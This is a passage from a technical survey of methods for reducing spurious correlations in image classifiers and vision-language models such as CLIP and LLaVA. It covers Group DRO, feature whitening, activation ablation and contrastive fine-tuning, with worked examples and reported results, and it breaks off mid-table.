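The method also fails if the encoder doesn't represent the concept. Kirichenko and colleagues made pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle determined the label, but in training the digit always matched it. A small network trained from scratch relied entirely on the digit, and a new last layer fitted to balanced data couldn't reliably recover the vehicle. When the digit and vehicle disagreed in just 1% of the training pictures, the new layer did almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. Recovery also worked when the digit always matched the label, if the bottom half showed something easier, such as a coat or a dress.

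CLIP was trained on so many images of birds that its features very likely separate the common species. They are less likely to distinguish a rare sign of disease in a chest X-ray. One can test this by fitting a linear classifier to the frozen features of a balanced set of images and measuring its worst-group accuracy on new ones. If the accuracy is high, the features contain the concept in a form that later layers can use. Low accuracy suggests that the encoder needs training, although a more complex classifier might still detect the concept.

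This test is also useful for generative models, even though a separate classifier doesn't change their output. If the features of LLaVA's encoder separate the birds well but its answers still depend on the water in the background, the projector or the language model is the first part to fine-tune.

### Whitening the features first

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that whitening the features can improve a final classifier without group labels. Whitening centres the features, removes the correlations between them and rescales them to vary equally in every direction.

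It helps because of a side effect of the usual penalty on large weights. Let λ<sub>j</sub> be the variance of the features along direction *j*, and *v<sub>j</sub>* the effect on the classifier's score of moving one standard deviation in that direction. The penalty is then proportional to

$$\sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

Suppose that the direction separating lakes from forests has a variance of 25 and the one separating the two kinds of bird has a variance of 1. The penalty for using the background is then 1/25 of the penalty for using the bird to the same extent. After whitening, both directions have a variance of 1 and the same penalty, so the classifier relies more on whichever fits the labels better. This is the bird direction, because the bird always matches the label and the background doesn't for the exceptions.

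Holstege and colleagues work this out for a simplified model with one feature for the concept, one for the cue and many for noise. Let ρ be the correlation between cue and label, σ² the variance of the noise in each of the two main features, and ζ = 1 + σ². With many images and even more noise features, the weights after whitening approach

$$w_{\text{concept}}=\frac{\zeta-\rho^2}{\zeta^2-\rho^2},\qquad w_{\text{cue}}=\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{\zeta^2-\rho^2}$$

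once the cue is measured on the same scale as the concept. If the cue matches the label in 90% of images, ρ is 0.8, and with σ² = 0.01 the weights are 0.97 for the concept and 0.02 for the cue. But as the match approaches 100%, both weights approach 0.50. Whitening removes the advantage of a feature that varies a lot, but it can't replace counterexamples.

On Waterbirds, whitening the features of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points. Scaling each feature to the same variance lowered it by about 10 points, because the features were still correlated. Whitening also helped on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are the spurious cue. Combining whitening with DFR improved the result on Waterbirds but had no significant effect on CelebA.

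The method assumes that the cue varies more than the concept. This assumption is plausible for a background that fills most of the picture, but less so for a small cue such as a clip on a patient's clothing. Whitening can also magnify noise, especially when there are about as many features as images, so Holstege and colleagues use an adjusted estimate of the variances. They didn't test CLIP, but whitening also improved accuracy on Waterbirds with a vision transformer trained without text.

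### Giving the worst group more weight

When training updates more than the last layer, the loss itself can correct for the sizes of the groups. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks in 2019, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights and *L<sub>g</sub>* for the average loss on group *g*. Training on the single worst group at each step would be unstable, so the algorithm gives every group a weight *q<sub>g</sub>* and raises it faster for groups with a higher loss:

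$$q_g^{\text{new}}=\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

The model then takes an ordinary training step in which each group's loss counts in proportion to its new weight. The step size η controls how quickly the weights change. With four invented losses, equal starting weights and η = 0.5, one step looks like this:

| Group | Loss | Old weight | Old weight × e<sup>0.5 × loss</sup> | New weight |
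|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.276 | 0.19 |
| Concept-only | 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.556 | 0.37 |
| Cue-only | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.392 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.263 | 0.18 |

Dividing each number in the fourth column by their sum, 1.49, gives the new weights. Waterbirds on land now account for 67% of the weighted loss. With the same losses, they would account for 11% in ordinary training, where each group is weighted by its number of images (from 56 to 3,498). If the losses stayed the same for a second step, this group's weight would rise to 0.51. Once the model improves on this group, another may have the largest weight.

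A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues found that this came close to Group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) and CelebA (83.3% against 88.9%). On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, compared with 77.7% for Group DRO and 66.4% for ordinary training. Equal sampling is a reasonable first attempt on images, since it has no step size to tune. Group DRO is worth the extra work if one group remains much harder than the others. But if a group is hard because its labels are wrong, Group DRO will give more weight to the mislabeled examples.

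#### Why the weights need regularisation

Neither kind of weighting has much effect once the network has memorised the training set, because a loss near zero stays near zero whatever its weight. On CelebA, Group DRO with ordinary settings had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, the same as training without it. Sagawa and colleagues then increased the penalty on large network weights a thousandfold, which kept the network from fitting every image. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with Group DRO but fell to 37.8% with ordinary training. Under the stronger penalty the network makes some errors on the training set, and the group weights determine which groups those errors fall in.

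Models also tend to do worse on new images than on training images when a group is small. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added *C*/√*n<sub>g</sub>* to each group's loss, where *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of training images in the group. With *C* = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

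#### When to stop

Stopping early also prevents memorisation. After each pass through the data, one measures accuracy on every group in a validation set, and at the end keeps the version of the model with the highest worst-group accuracy. Choosing by average accuracy could select a later version that is slightly better on landbirds in forests and much worse on waterbirds there. Early stopping doesn't replace the weighting. When Sagawa and colleagues trained for only a few passes on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% with Group DRO and 25.0% with ordinary training.

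This procedure requires concept and cue labels for every validation image, and Group DRO also requires them for the training images. The detector that found the cue can supply most of the cue labels, with a person checking the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues report that Group DRO can still work well when the groups are imperfectly specified.

The validation set also needs enough images from the rare groups to compare model versions reliably. In the split used by Holstege and colleagues, the validation set contains 13 waterbirds on land, so one image changes that group's accuracy by 7.7 points. At a true accuracy of 85%, the standard error is about 10 points with 13 images and 2.5 points with 200. If the best of many versions were chosen using 13 images, the choice would depend partly on chance. The chosen version needs a separate test set regardless of group size.

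### Removing a direction from the activations

Another approach is to find the direction in the model's internal numbers that represents the cue and subtract it. If the columns of *Q* are perpendicular directions of length one that represent water, the corrected version of an embedding *e* is

$$e'=e-\lambda\,QQ^{\top}e$$

With λ = 1 the subtraction removes the water directions completely, and with λ = 0.5 it removes half.

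Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, apply this to CLIP's image embeddings in a method called DIAL. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, ideally with one meaning per direction. DIAL uses CLIP itself to sort the images by whether they show the cue, and gives each direction *f<sub>j</sub>* the score

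$$S_j=(\text{mean activation with cue}-\text{mean activation without})\times\cos(f_j,\,\text{text embedding of the cue})$$

Suppose that a "lake" direction has a mean activation of 0.8 with water and 0.1 without, and a cosine of 0.3, so its score is 0.21. A "webbed feet" direction might average 0.5 and 0.2, since most waterbirds are on water, and have a cosine of 0.1. Its score is only 0.03, but a cut-off below that would remove both directions. Yalavarthi and colleagues also warn that the subtraction can affect legitimate features that lie close to spurious ones. They limit the damage by correcting only images that seem atypical of their predicted class.

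DIAL needs no class or group labels, but it needs a description of the cue and a sparse autoencoder trained for the model. Its results vary widely. Worst-group accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.4% on photographs of skin lesions, but only from 44.8% to 48.3% on chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients. On Waterbirds, it rose 37 points with a large CLIP encoder and 11 with a smaller one. A variant that finds the cue automatically gained less than one point with the smaller encoder.

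#### Correcting selected parts of CLIP

A vision transformer's layers contain attention heads, units that gather information from different patches of the image. CLIP's image embedding is approximately the sum of these heads' contributions, so a few heads can be corrected without changing the others. Yeo and colleagues take images whose background doesn't match the bird and compare the heads that matter most when CLIP misclassifies such an image with those that matter most when it classifies one correctly. Their method, Locate-Then-Correct, replaces the output of each head linked to errors with that head's average over the dataset, which removes any information about the particular image. It then strengthens the bird-related heads along directions computed from descriptions of the two classes.

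Strengthening the useful heads and silencing the spurious ones raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 49.7% to 73.3% with a ViT-B/16 encoder, and the strengthening contributed more. Finding the heads requires group labels, although 20% of the labels could be enough. When CLIP predicted the groups instead, the smallest encoder reached only 61.8%, while the two larger ones did slightly better than with true labels.

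Yeo and colleagues also silenced the same heads on CounterAnimal's unedited photographs. Accuracy on the harder pictures rose by only 0.2 to 1.1 points. The heads that encode the background in pasted pictures of birds therefore seem to be a poor guide to which heads encode it for other animals and in real scenes, and the search for heads may have to be repeated for each new association.

#### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

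In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) look for directions that represent an unwanted concept, either with a sparse autoencoder or by analysing how ordinary fine-tuning changes the model's activations. They then fine-tune the model with these directions projected out, so it can't use the concept to lower its loss and has to learn another way to get the right answer. After training, they turn off the projection and run the model with its new weights.

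Removing the relevant directions can work even when every training example contains the cue. In one task, a language model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun, but every training example also fitted a stereotype about gender and profession. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model mostly failed on examples that reversed the stereotype. In some cases across this and similarly designed tasks, removing the directions raised accuracy on reversed examples from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

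How well the method works depends on which directions are removed. In a separate experiment, kh4dien and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, which also made them give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Removing directions that people had judged relevant prevented more of these answers than removing random ones. The method failed on a task that required separating two related points of grammar, because the researchers couldn't isolate a direction for each. A model may also represent the concept in directions that nobody removed, or learn a different cue.

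All of these experiments used text models. The equivalent for a vision-language model would be to project out "water" while training on waterbirds. It is an open question whether that works. An association from pre-training could also return when the projection is switched off, because the weights that read the water direction may not have changed.

| Method | What it removes | When | Changes the model's weights? |
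|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL | Directions in the image embedding | Each time the model is used | No |
| Locate-Then-Correct | Outputs of selected attention heads | Each time the model is used | No |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Directions in internal activations | During training only | Yes |

### From situation to choice

| Situation | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|
| Fixed classes, and a balanced linear test finds the concept in the frozen features | Retrain the last layer on balanced images that the encoder hasn't trained on |
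| Class labels but no group labels for training | Whiten the features before fitting the classifier, and label the groups in a test set |
| Group labels for all training images, and more than the last layer needs to change | Sample the groups equally, then try Group DRO if one group lags, with strong regularisation and early stopping |
| No counterexamples | Collect them or make them by pasting, and treat concept ablation as an experiment if neither is possible |
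| The encoder doesn't represent the concept | Train the encoder, with LoRA first, on varied images of the concept and a retain set |
| A dual encoder has to keep its zero-shot abilities, and training it isn't possible | Try DIAL or Locate-Then-Correct, and test the result on unedited photographs |
| A generative model's encoder separates the concept from the cue, but its answers don't | Keep the encoder frozen and train the projector or LoRA matrices in the language model |
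| Both the encoder and the answers of a generative model fail | Add LoRA to the encoder and train the projector with it |

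## Contrastive fine-tuning of models that match images to text

One way to fine-tune CLIP is to put a new classification layer on its image encoder. As Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) point out in *StarFT*, this discards the text of the labels, so the model can no longer classify images by new descriptions. Contrastive fine-tuning instead turns each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a duck", and continues training with the CLIP loss. This loss compares an image only with the captions in its own batch, so whether the training breaks a spurious association depends largely on which images share a batch.

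### A worked batch

Suppose the target concept is "duck", the cue is water, and a batch contains pictures of a duck on a lake and a sparrow in a forest. We will later add a cue-only picture of a crow over a lake. The table gives invented similarities between pictures and captions.

| Picture | "duck" | "sparrow" | "crow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on a lake | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Sparrow in a forest | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
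| Crow over a lake | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

Dividing by a temperature of 0.05 turns the duck picture's similarities to the first two captions into exponents of 6 and 4. Its own caption has a share of e<sup>6</sup>/(e<sup>6</sup> + e<sup>4</sup>) = 0.88, which adds −log 0.88 = 0.13 to the loss. The sparrow picture adds 0.02. Comparing each caption with the two pictures adds 0.02 for "duck" and 0.13 for "sparrow". Dividing the total of 0.29 by 2*N* = 4 gives a loss of 0.07. The loss is this low even if the model recognises the duck mostly by the lake.

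Adding the crow and its caption raises the loss to 0.56. The crow picture is more similar to "duck" than to "crow", so its own caption has a share of only 0.22 and adds 1.53 to the sum before the division. The caption "duck" is now compared with two pictures of a lake, and the share of the correct one falls from 0.98 to 0.59.

The gradient determines which embeddings move. Let *s<sub>ij</sub>* be the similarity between picture *i* and caption *j*, *p<sub>ij</sub>* the caption's share among all captions for that picture, and *q<sub>ij</sub>* the picture's share among all pictures for that caption. Then

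$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}}{\partial s_{ij}}=\frac{1}{2N\tau}\left(2\cdot\mathbb{1}[i=j]-p_{ij}-q_{ij}\right)$$

Training pulls the two embeddings together when the bracket is positive and pushes them apart when it is negative. For the caption "duck", the bracket is 0.592 for the duck picture, −1.115 for the crow picture and −0.027 for the sparrow picture. The caption and the duck picture therefore move towards each other, while the caption and the crow picture move apart.

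If a picture's embedding is roughly the sum of an object part and a background part, as Zaazou and Thomas assume for BAP, the bracket also shows how each part's similarity to "duck" changes. The lake is in two pictures, so its value is 0.592 − 1.115 = −0.523.

| Part of the picture | Batch of two | Batch with the crow |
|---|---|---|
| Duck | +0.14 | +0.59 |
| Lake | +0.14 | −0.52 |
| Crow | – | −1.12 |
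| Sparrow and forest, each | −0.04 | −0.03 |

In the batch of two, training pulls the lake towards "duck" as strongly as it pulls the duck itself, but when the batch includes the crow picture, training pushes the lake away from that caption. If training updates only the projection layers, this also affects pictures outside the batch, because the same matrix produces every image embedding. Pushing the crow picture away from "duck" therefore tends to lower the caption's similarity to other pictures of lakes.

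A random batch of 32 Waterbirds pictures has no landbird on water 29% of the time and no waterbird on land 69% of the time, so it is worth choosing batches that include both. Captions made from class labels cause another problem because they repeat. If a batch contains two duck pictures, the CLIP loss pushes each picture away from the other's caption, even though that caption also describes it correctly.

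### Adding terms for the class and the cue

The loss of Yang and colleagues adds terms that compare images with images and texts with texts. For an example *i*, let *P* be the examples in the batch that count as similar to it and *Q* those that count as different. With *e* for the embeddings, each term is the average of

$$-\log\frac{e^{\,e_i\cdot e_p/\tau}}{\sum_{p'\in P}e^{\,e_i\cdot e_{p'}/\tau}+\sum_{q\in Q}e^{\,e_i\cdot e_q/\tau}}$$

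over all *i* and all *p* in *P*. The four terms differ in whether they use image or text embeddings and in how they choose *P* and *Q*.

| Term | Pulls together | Pushes apart |
|---|---|---|
| Class, images | Two pictures of waterbirds | A waterbird and a landbird |
| Class, text | Two wordings of the waterbird caption | Waterbird and landbird captions |
| Cue, images | Two pictures of waterbirds on water | A waterbird on water and a bird from any other group |
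| Cue, text | Texts for the same group | Texts for different groups |

Yang and colleagues describe the cue terms in two ways. Their example separates all four groups, as in the table, but their formal definition sorts examples only by the cue, so it would also pull waterbirds on water towards landbirds on water.

Grouping pictures by background might seem to strengthen the association. But zero-shot classification depends only on the difference between an image's similarities to the two captions. If *v*<sub>W</sub> and *v*<sub>L</sub> are the waterbird and landbird captions, and an image embedding is again the sum of two parts, this difference is

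$$u\cdot(v_W-v_L)=u_{\text{bird}}\cdot(v_W-v_L)+u_{\text{background}}\cdot(v_W-v_L)$$

The second part is zero if the background direction is perpendicular to the difference between the captions. The four groups could then form the corners of a rectangle, with the kind of bird changing along one side and the background along the other. The embedding would still represent the lake, but the lake wouldn't affect the choice of bird. The class and cue terms together may encourage this arrangement, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

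The total loss is the unweighted sum of the CLIP loss and the four terms. In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues used both class terms and only one of the two cue terms. They froze both encoders and trained the projection layers, because this gave higher average and worst-group accuracy in preliminary tests. The captions came from 80 templates.

#### When text can replace cue labels

The image version of the cue term requires every training picture to be labelled for whether the cue is present. The text version works without these labels, but only if the model already connects the cue's name with its appearance. Yang and colleagues think CLIP has learned this connection well for babies, water and land. They consider the image version more realistic for a rare or specialised cue, such as metal clips in a chest X-ray. A quick way to test for the connection is to label a few dozen pictures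 by hand and measure whether the original model can sort them by the cue's name.

Even the text version needs group labels for the validation set, because Yang and colleagues kept the version of each model with the highest worst-group accuracy on that set.

Estimating labels takes less work than assigning them all by hand. In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) label ten pictures from each group, then average the embeddings of pictures with the cue and, separately, of those without it. They give every other picture the label of the closer average. With forty labelled pictures, the method reached an AUROC of 0.95 on Waterbirds. The AUROC was lower (0.81) for a smaller cue, rulers in photographs of skin lesions.

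### What the added terms gained

The following table gives the accuracies that Yang and colleagues report on Waterbirds, with average accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second.

| Training | CLIP, ResNet-50 | CLIP, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 90.8% / 44.9% | 88.5% / 34.0% |
| Ordinary classification training | 93.5% / 54.4% | 96.8% / 58.1% |
| Group DRO | 83.3% / 73.7% | 94.1% / 90.8% |
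| CLIP loss only | 81.3% / 77.1% | 97.2% / 89.7% |
| CLIP loss, class terms and text cue term | 84.7% / 77.5% | 97.1% / 89.7% |
| CLIP loss, class terms and image cue term | 83.2% / 77.5% | 96.9% / 90.5% |

Yang and colleagues emphasise the improvement over ordinary classification training, which is 23 points with the ResNet-50 and 32 with the vision transformer. Almost all of it comes from the CLIP loss. On the ResNet-50, the added terms raised worst-group accuracy by 0.4 points. On the transformer, the image version raised it by 0.8 points, the text version did not raise it, and Group DRO scored slightly higher than both. The paper does not report the spread across repeated runs. In Nadir and colleagues' experiments on the same dataset, results typically varied by 0.8 to 4.8 points from run to run, depending on the method, so the gains from the added terms could be chance.

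The terms did more for average accuracy on the ResNet-50. The text version raised it by 3.4 points, and all four terms together raised it by 5.6 points and worst-group accuracy by 1.1. Average accuracy was still well below the 93.5% of ordinary training, so the abstract's statement that the method maintains the same average accuracy holds for the transformer but not for the ResNet-50.

Some combinations of loss terms did worse than the CLIP loss alone. Without the class term for images, worst-group accuracy on the ResNet-50 was 72.0% with the image cue term and 75.1% with the text cue term. Separating examples by cue evidently works only if the loss also separates the classes. The added terms changed the models' attribution maps more than their accuracy.

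#### Why the CLIP loss did so well

The CLIP loss may have helped partly by correcting for the small number of waterbirds. Suppose that a batch contains *n*<sub>L</sub> identical landbird captions and *n*<sub>W</sub> identical waterbird captions. If *s*<sub>L</sub> and *s*<sub>W</sub> are a landbird picture's similarities to them, divided by the temperature, the image side of its loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_L}}{n_Le^{s_L}+n_We^{s_W}}=\log n_L-\log\frac{e^{s_L+\log n_L}}{e^{s_L+\log n_L}+e^{s_W+\log n_W}}$$

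The last part is an ordinary classification loss that adds log(*n*<sub>L</sub>/*n*<sub>W</sub>) to the common class's score relative to the rare one's during training. This offset is absent at test time, so the model becomes less likely to predict "landbird". That would help the transformer, whose worst group was waterbirds on land, but it can't explain the improvement on the ResNet-50, whose worst group was landbirds on water.

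In *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025) apply this correction deliberately, to groups instead of classes. Their method trains a linear classifier on frozen CLIP features and needs no group labels. It first removes the directions of the class names from the features and trains a preliminary classifier on what remains. That classifier has to rely more on cues, so the pictures it misclassifies tend to be those that contradict the association. On the Waterbirds training set, it misclassified 80.4% of the worst group, and 44.3% of the pictures it misclassified belonged to that group. An earlier method, which used the errors of a model trained in the ordinary way, found 78.6% of the group with a precision of 24.1%. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also replaces the captions with a classification layer when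 it corrects CLIP on Waterbirds.

#### The pacifier

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the ResNet-50 version of CLIP on two ImageNet classes, pacifiers and water bottles, to correct its association between pacifiers and babies. The text version of their loss raised worst-group accuracy from 30.8% to 96.2%. Ordinary classification training reached the same worst-group accuracy, and both methods averaged 94.9% overall. Group DRO reached 93.1% on the worst group, and the CLIP loss alone reached 91.7%.

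These differences amount to very few pictures. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pacifiers, and 30.8% and 96.2% would fit 8 and 25 correct answers out of 26 pictures without a baby. That would mean about half of the pacifiers appear without a baby. If the training pictures are similar, ordinary training had plenty of counterexamples, which would explain why it did as well as the special loss. The experiment also covered only two classes, so it doesn't show whether the corrected model can still tell a pacifier from other objects in ImageNet.

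### How contrastive training can add an association

Contrastive fine-tuning did well on Waterbirds when the training set included waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Without such pictures, fine-tuning can make a model worse. After Kim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with the contrastive loss, its accuracy on the two Waterbirds groups with mismatched backgrounds was lower than the original CLIP's.

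Their method, StarFT, tries to prevent this by describing possible cues in words. A language model lists kinds of cue, such as background, texture and resolution, and then examples of each. StarFT adds these to the captions, as in "a photo of a sparrow on the beach". For each picture, it computes how the model divides its probability among the altered captions of other classes, and compares the result *q* with that of the original CLIP, *q̃*:

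$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde{q}_i\,\|\,q_i)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal. If the original CLIP assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to two altered captions and the fine-tuned model assigns them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.15. The weight λ starts at 0.5 and falls steadily during training.

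Kim and colleagues report that StarFT raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 14.3% and average accuracy by 3.0%, without any training on that dataset. On four harder versions of ImageNet, a ViT-B/16 encoder averaged 64.4% with StarFT, 60.6% with the contrastive loss alone and 59.5% without fine-tuning. Like the imitation method of Xiao and colleagues, StarFT is better suited to preventing a new association than to removing one that CLIP already has.

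### Pulling different backgrounds together

SpurCon does nearly the opposite of Yang and colleagues' cue term for images. That term pushes a waterbird on water away from a waterbird on land, whereas SpurCon pulls them together. It trains a small network on top of CLIP's frozen image encoder. For each picture *i*, it divides the other pictures of the same class into three sets *P*<sub>1</sub>, *P*<sub>2</sub> and *P*<sub>3</sub>, and minimises

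$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{\alpha_k}{|P_k(i)|}\sum_{p\in P_k(i)}\log\frac{e^{\cos(z_i,z_p)/\tau}}{\sum_{a\neq i}e^{\cos(z_i,z_a)/\tau}}$$

where *z* is the small network's output. For a mallard on a lake, the first set contains mallards on land and has a weight of 4. Other mallards on water have a weight of 2, and waterbirds of other species a weight of 1. Dividing by the size of each set means that one mallard in a forest counts as much as ten would. In medical images, the patient takes the place of the species, so the highest weight goes to scans of one patient that have the same diagnosis but differ in the cue, such as a chest tube.

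After training, a logistic regression classifies the new embeddings. These are the results of Nadir and colleagues on Waterbirds, all with estimated cue labels where the method uses them:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on CLIP features | 89.0% | 58.1% |
| The same, with rare groups weighted more | 88.6% | 79.4% |
| Contrastive Adapters | 86.1% | 77.7% |
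| Deep Feature Reweighting (ResNet-50) | 87.2% | 82.2% |
| SpurCon | 94.5% | 87.1% |

Contrastive Adapters (2022) also trains a small network on CLIP's features to bring pictures of the same class together. SpurCon beat Contrastive Adapters by 9.4 points, but Contrastive Adapters also lost to simply giving rare groups more weight. SpurCon's comparison with Deep Feature Reweighting is less informative because the paper that introduced that method reported 92.9% on Waterbirds with true group labels.

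An experiment on artificial pictures isolates the effect of the weights. The model had to tell shapes with one hole from shapes with two, and the cue was a striped or dotted background. Worst-group accuracy was 60.3% with equal weights, 78.5% with extra weight only on pairs with different backgrounds, and 80.7% with all three weights different. Most of the gain therefore came from the extra weight on pairs with different backgrounds.

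The method's lead was smaller on medical images. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.0% on chest X-rays and 65.0% on skin lesions, compared with 71.0% and 58.6% for the reweighted linear classifier. The method also depends on reasonably accurate cue labels. When Nadir and colleagues corrupted 20% of the estimated labels for the skin lesions, its worst-group accuracy fell to 54.7%, below that of the linear classifier.

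Pulling backgrounds together makes the embedding less able to represent them, and BAP has the same effect. This matters less for SpurCon because it leaves the original encoder unchanged. But SpurCon's new embeddings no longer match CLIP's text embeddings, so the corrected model can only classify images into a fixed set of classes. Someone who needs zero-shot classification would have to adapt the method.

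### Comparing regions instead of whole images

The training stage of RAVL separates a butterfly from a flower within a single picture, whereas a loss on whole images can do so only by comparing different pictures. Varma and colleagues designed this stage for images with free-text captions and no class or group labels. The method first searches each caption for the name of a class and uses it as the picture's label. It then divides the picture into regions and marks those in the top-ranked cluster from its discovery stage as spurious. For pictures of butterflies, that cluster might contain flowers.

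Let *R<sub>i</sub>* be the remaining regions of picture *i*, *y<sub>i</sub>* its label, and *S* all the spurious regions in the batch. Write σ(*r*, *y*) for e to the power of the similarity between region *r* and label *y* divided by the temperature, and σ<sub>max</sub>(*R*, *y*) for the highest such value in a set of regions. The first part of the loss is

$$L_R^i=-\log\frac{\sigma_{\max}(R_i,y_i)}{\sum_j\sigma_{\max}(R_i,y_j)+\sum_{r\in S}\max_k\sigma(r,y_k)}$$

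The loss pulls only the best-matching ordinary region towards the picture's own label, because a picture of a butterfly may also contain leaves, which shouldn't have to match "butterfly". It also pushes the ordinary regions away from other labels. The last sum in the loss pushes each spurious region away from whichever label it matches best.

Suppose a butterfly's region has a similarity of 0.30 to "butterfly" and 0.20 to "spider", and the batch's only spurious region is a flower with a similarity of 0.28 to "butterfly" and less to "spider". With a temperature of 0.05, this part of the loss is −log(403/(403 + 55 + 270)) = 0.59. If training lowers the flower's similarity to "butterfly" to 0.18, the loss falls to 0.20. The model can't lower the loss by using the flower to recognise the butterfly, because the flower's similarity appears only in the denominator.

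The second part starts from the label and compares regions:

$$L_A^i=-\log\frac{\sigma_{\max}(R_i,y_i)}{\sigma_{\max}(R_i,y_i)+\sum_{j:\,y_j\neq y_i}\sigma_{\max}(R_j,y_i)+\sum_{r\in S}\sigma(r,y_i)}$$

Fine-tuning pulls the best-matching region of the butterfly picture toward the label "butterfly" and pushes away every flower and the best-matching ordinary regions of pictures with other labels. The complete loss weights the CLIP loss by 0.8 and the sum of the two region terms by 0.2. Varma and colleagues trained the whole image encoder and froze the text encoder.

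#### What the region terms gained

Varma and colleagues tested the loss on models with planted associations between objects in COCO photographs. The table shows averages over the 106 cases in which more than 80% of the ten most typical regions from the discovery stage contained the planted feature.

| Training | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP loss only | 64.6% | 31.0% |
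| CLIP loss, rare groups sampled more often | 66.7% | 37.7% |
| CLIP loss with Group DRO | 68.8% | 31.1% |
| Yang and colleagues' loss, image terms only | 69.2% | 30.7% |
| RAVL | 70.2% | 40.8% |

The paper's "up to 8.2%" improvement in worst-group accuracy is relative. RAVL reached 40.8%, which is 3.1 points above the next-best method's 37.7%. Sampling the rare groups more often can therefore provide most of the 9.8-point gain over the CLIP loss alone. RAVL's advantage was 4.7 points with a ResNet-101 encoder but only 0.6 with a ResNet-50, although it grew to 4.6 points in the ResNet-50 cases with the strongest associations.

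These averages leave out the cases where discovery did poorly. They cover only 106 of the 363 associations planted in photographs, or 29%. With a lower cut-off of 60%, which admits 192 cases, RAVL's lead over resampling shrinks to 1.3 points. A wrong cluster could also do harm. If discovery had marked butterfly wings as spurious, the loss would push them away from "butterfly". Even in the favourable cases, the corrected models misclassified about 59% of the worst group.

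The result for Yang and colleagues' loss agrees with their own experiments, where the added terms raised worst-group accuracy very little. But it doesn't test the full method, because the frozen text encoder ruled out the text terms and the group labels came from RAVL's discovery stage.

### Matching regions to phrases

The newer *Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also aligns regions with text, but for a different purpose, which is to help CLIP recognise objects in parts of a picture. Its method, SFF-CLIP, takes phrases such as "black car" from a caption and computes an attribution map for each one, showing how much each part of the picture contributes to its similarity to the phrase. It averages the picture's local features using the map as weights, then pulls the result towards the phrase and pushes it away from the other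 phrases in the batch. A contrastive loss on whole images and captions preserves the model's general abilities.

After training on COCO, the ViT-B/16 version correctly classified 62.2% of objects in marked boxes, compared with 41.4% for the original model and 44.7% after contrastive fine-tuning on whole images. It also improved at finding images from their captions, while several other region-based methods got worse. Zhao and colleagues tested region classification, object detection, segmentation and retrieval. They did not test for spurious associations, such as whether water in an image still makes the model predict a waterbird, and remark only that one example shows fewer "spurious matches to the background".

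SFF-CLIP could strengthen a spurious association, because the heat maps come from the model it is training. If CLIP recognises waterbirds partly by water, the heat map for "waterbird" may cover much of the lake, and the loss would then pull the lake's features towards "waterbird". SFF-CLIP gives less weight to phrases that match nothing in the picture, but this would not help here, because the lake would match "waterbird" strongly. RAVL avoids this error by excluding the cue's regions from the match. Anyone using SFF-CLIP to correct an association would need a similar exclusion, and a test on pictures of lakes without waterbirds.

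## Fine-tuning models that answer in words

A model that answers in words can name an absent object because the scene suggests it. Given a picture of a lake with no duck, it may answer "yes" to "Is there a duck in the image?" or mention a duck when describing the picture. Researchers call this object hallucination. The error can start in the image features, if those of the lake resemble those of a duck. It can also start in the language model, which may associate lakes with ducks even when the image features indicate only a lake.

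### Image features or expectations

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Language Priors* that many errors begin in the image features, especially when the answer is a single word and there is little text to mislead the model. Most earlier work blames the language model's expectations. Xu and Zhu's team asked LLaVA-1.5 ten yes-or-no questions about each photograph in a set from COCO. The similarity between the image's embedding and its caption's embedding averaged 0.158 across 500 photographs with no wrong answers and −0.122 across 500 with at least one wrong answer.

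That difference doesn't show which caused the other, because a crowded photograph with many small objects is harder to match to one caption and also leads to more wrong answers. Xu and colleagues therefore changed the quality of the visual input and measured accuracy on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in a picture.

| Change to LLaVA-1.5 | Average POPE accuracy |
|---|---|
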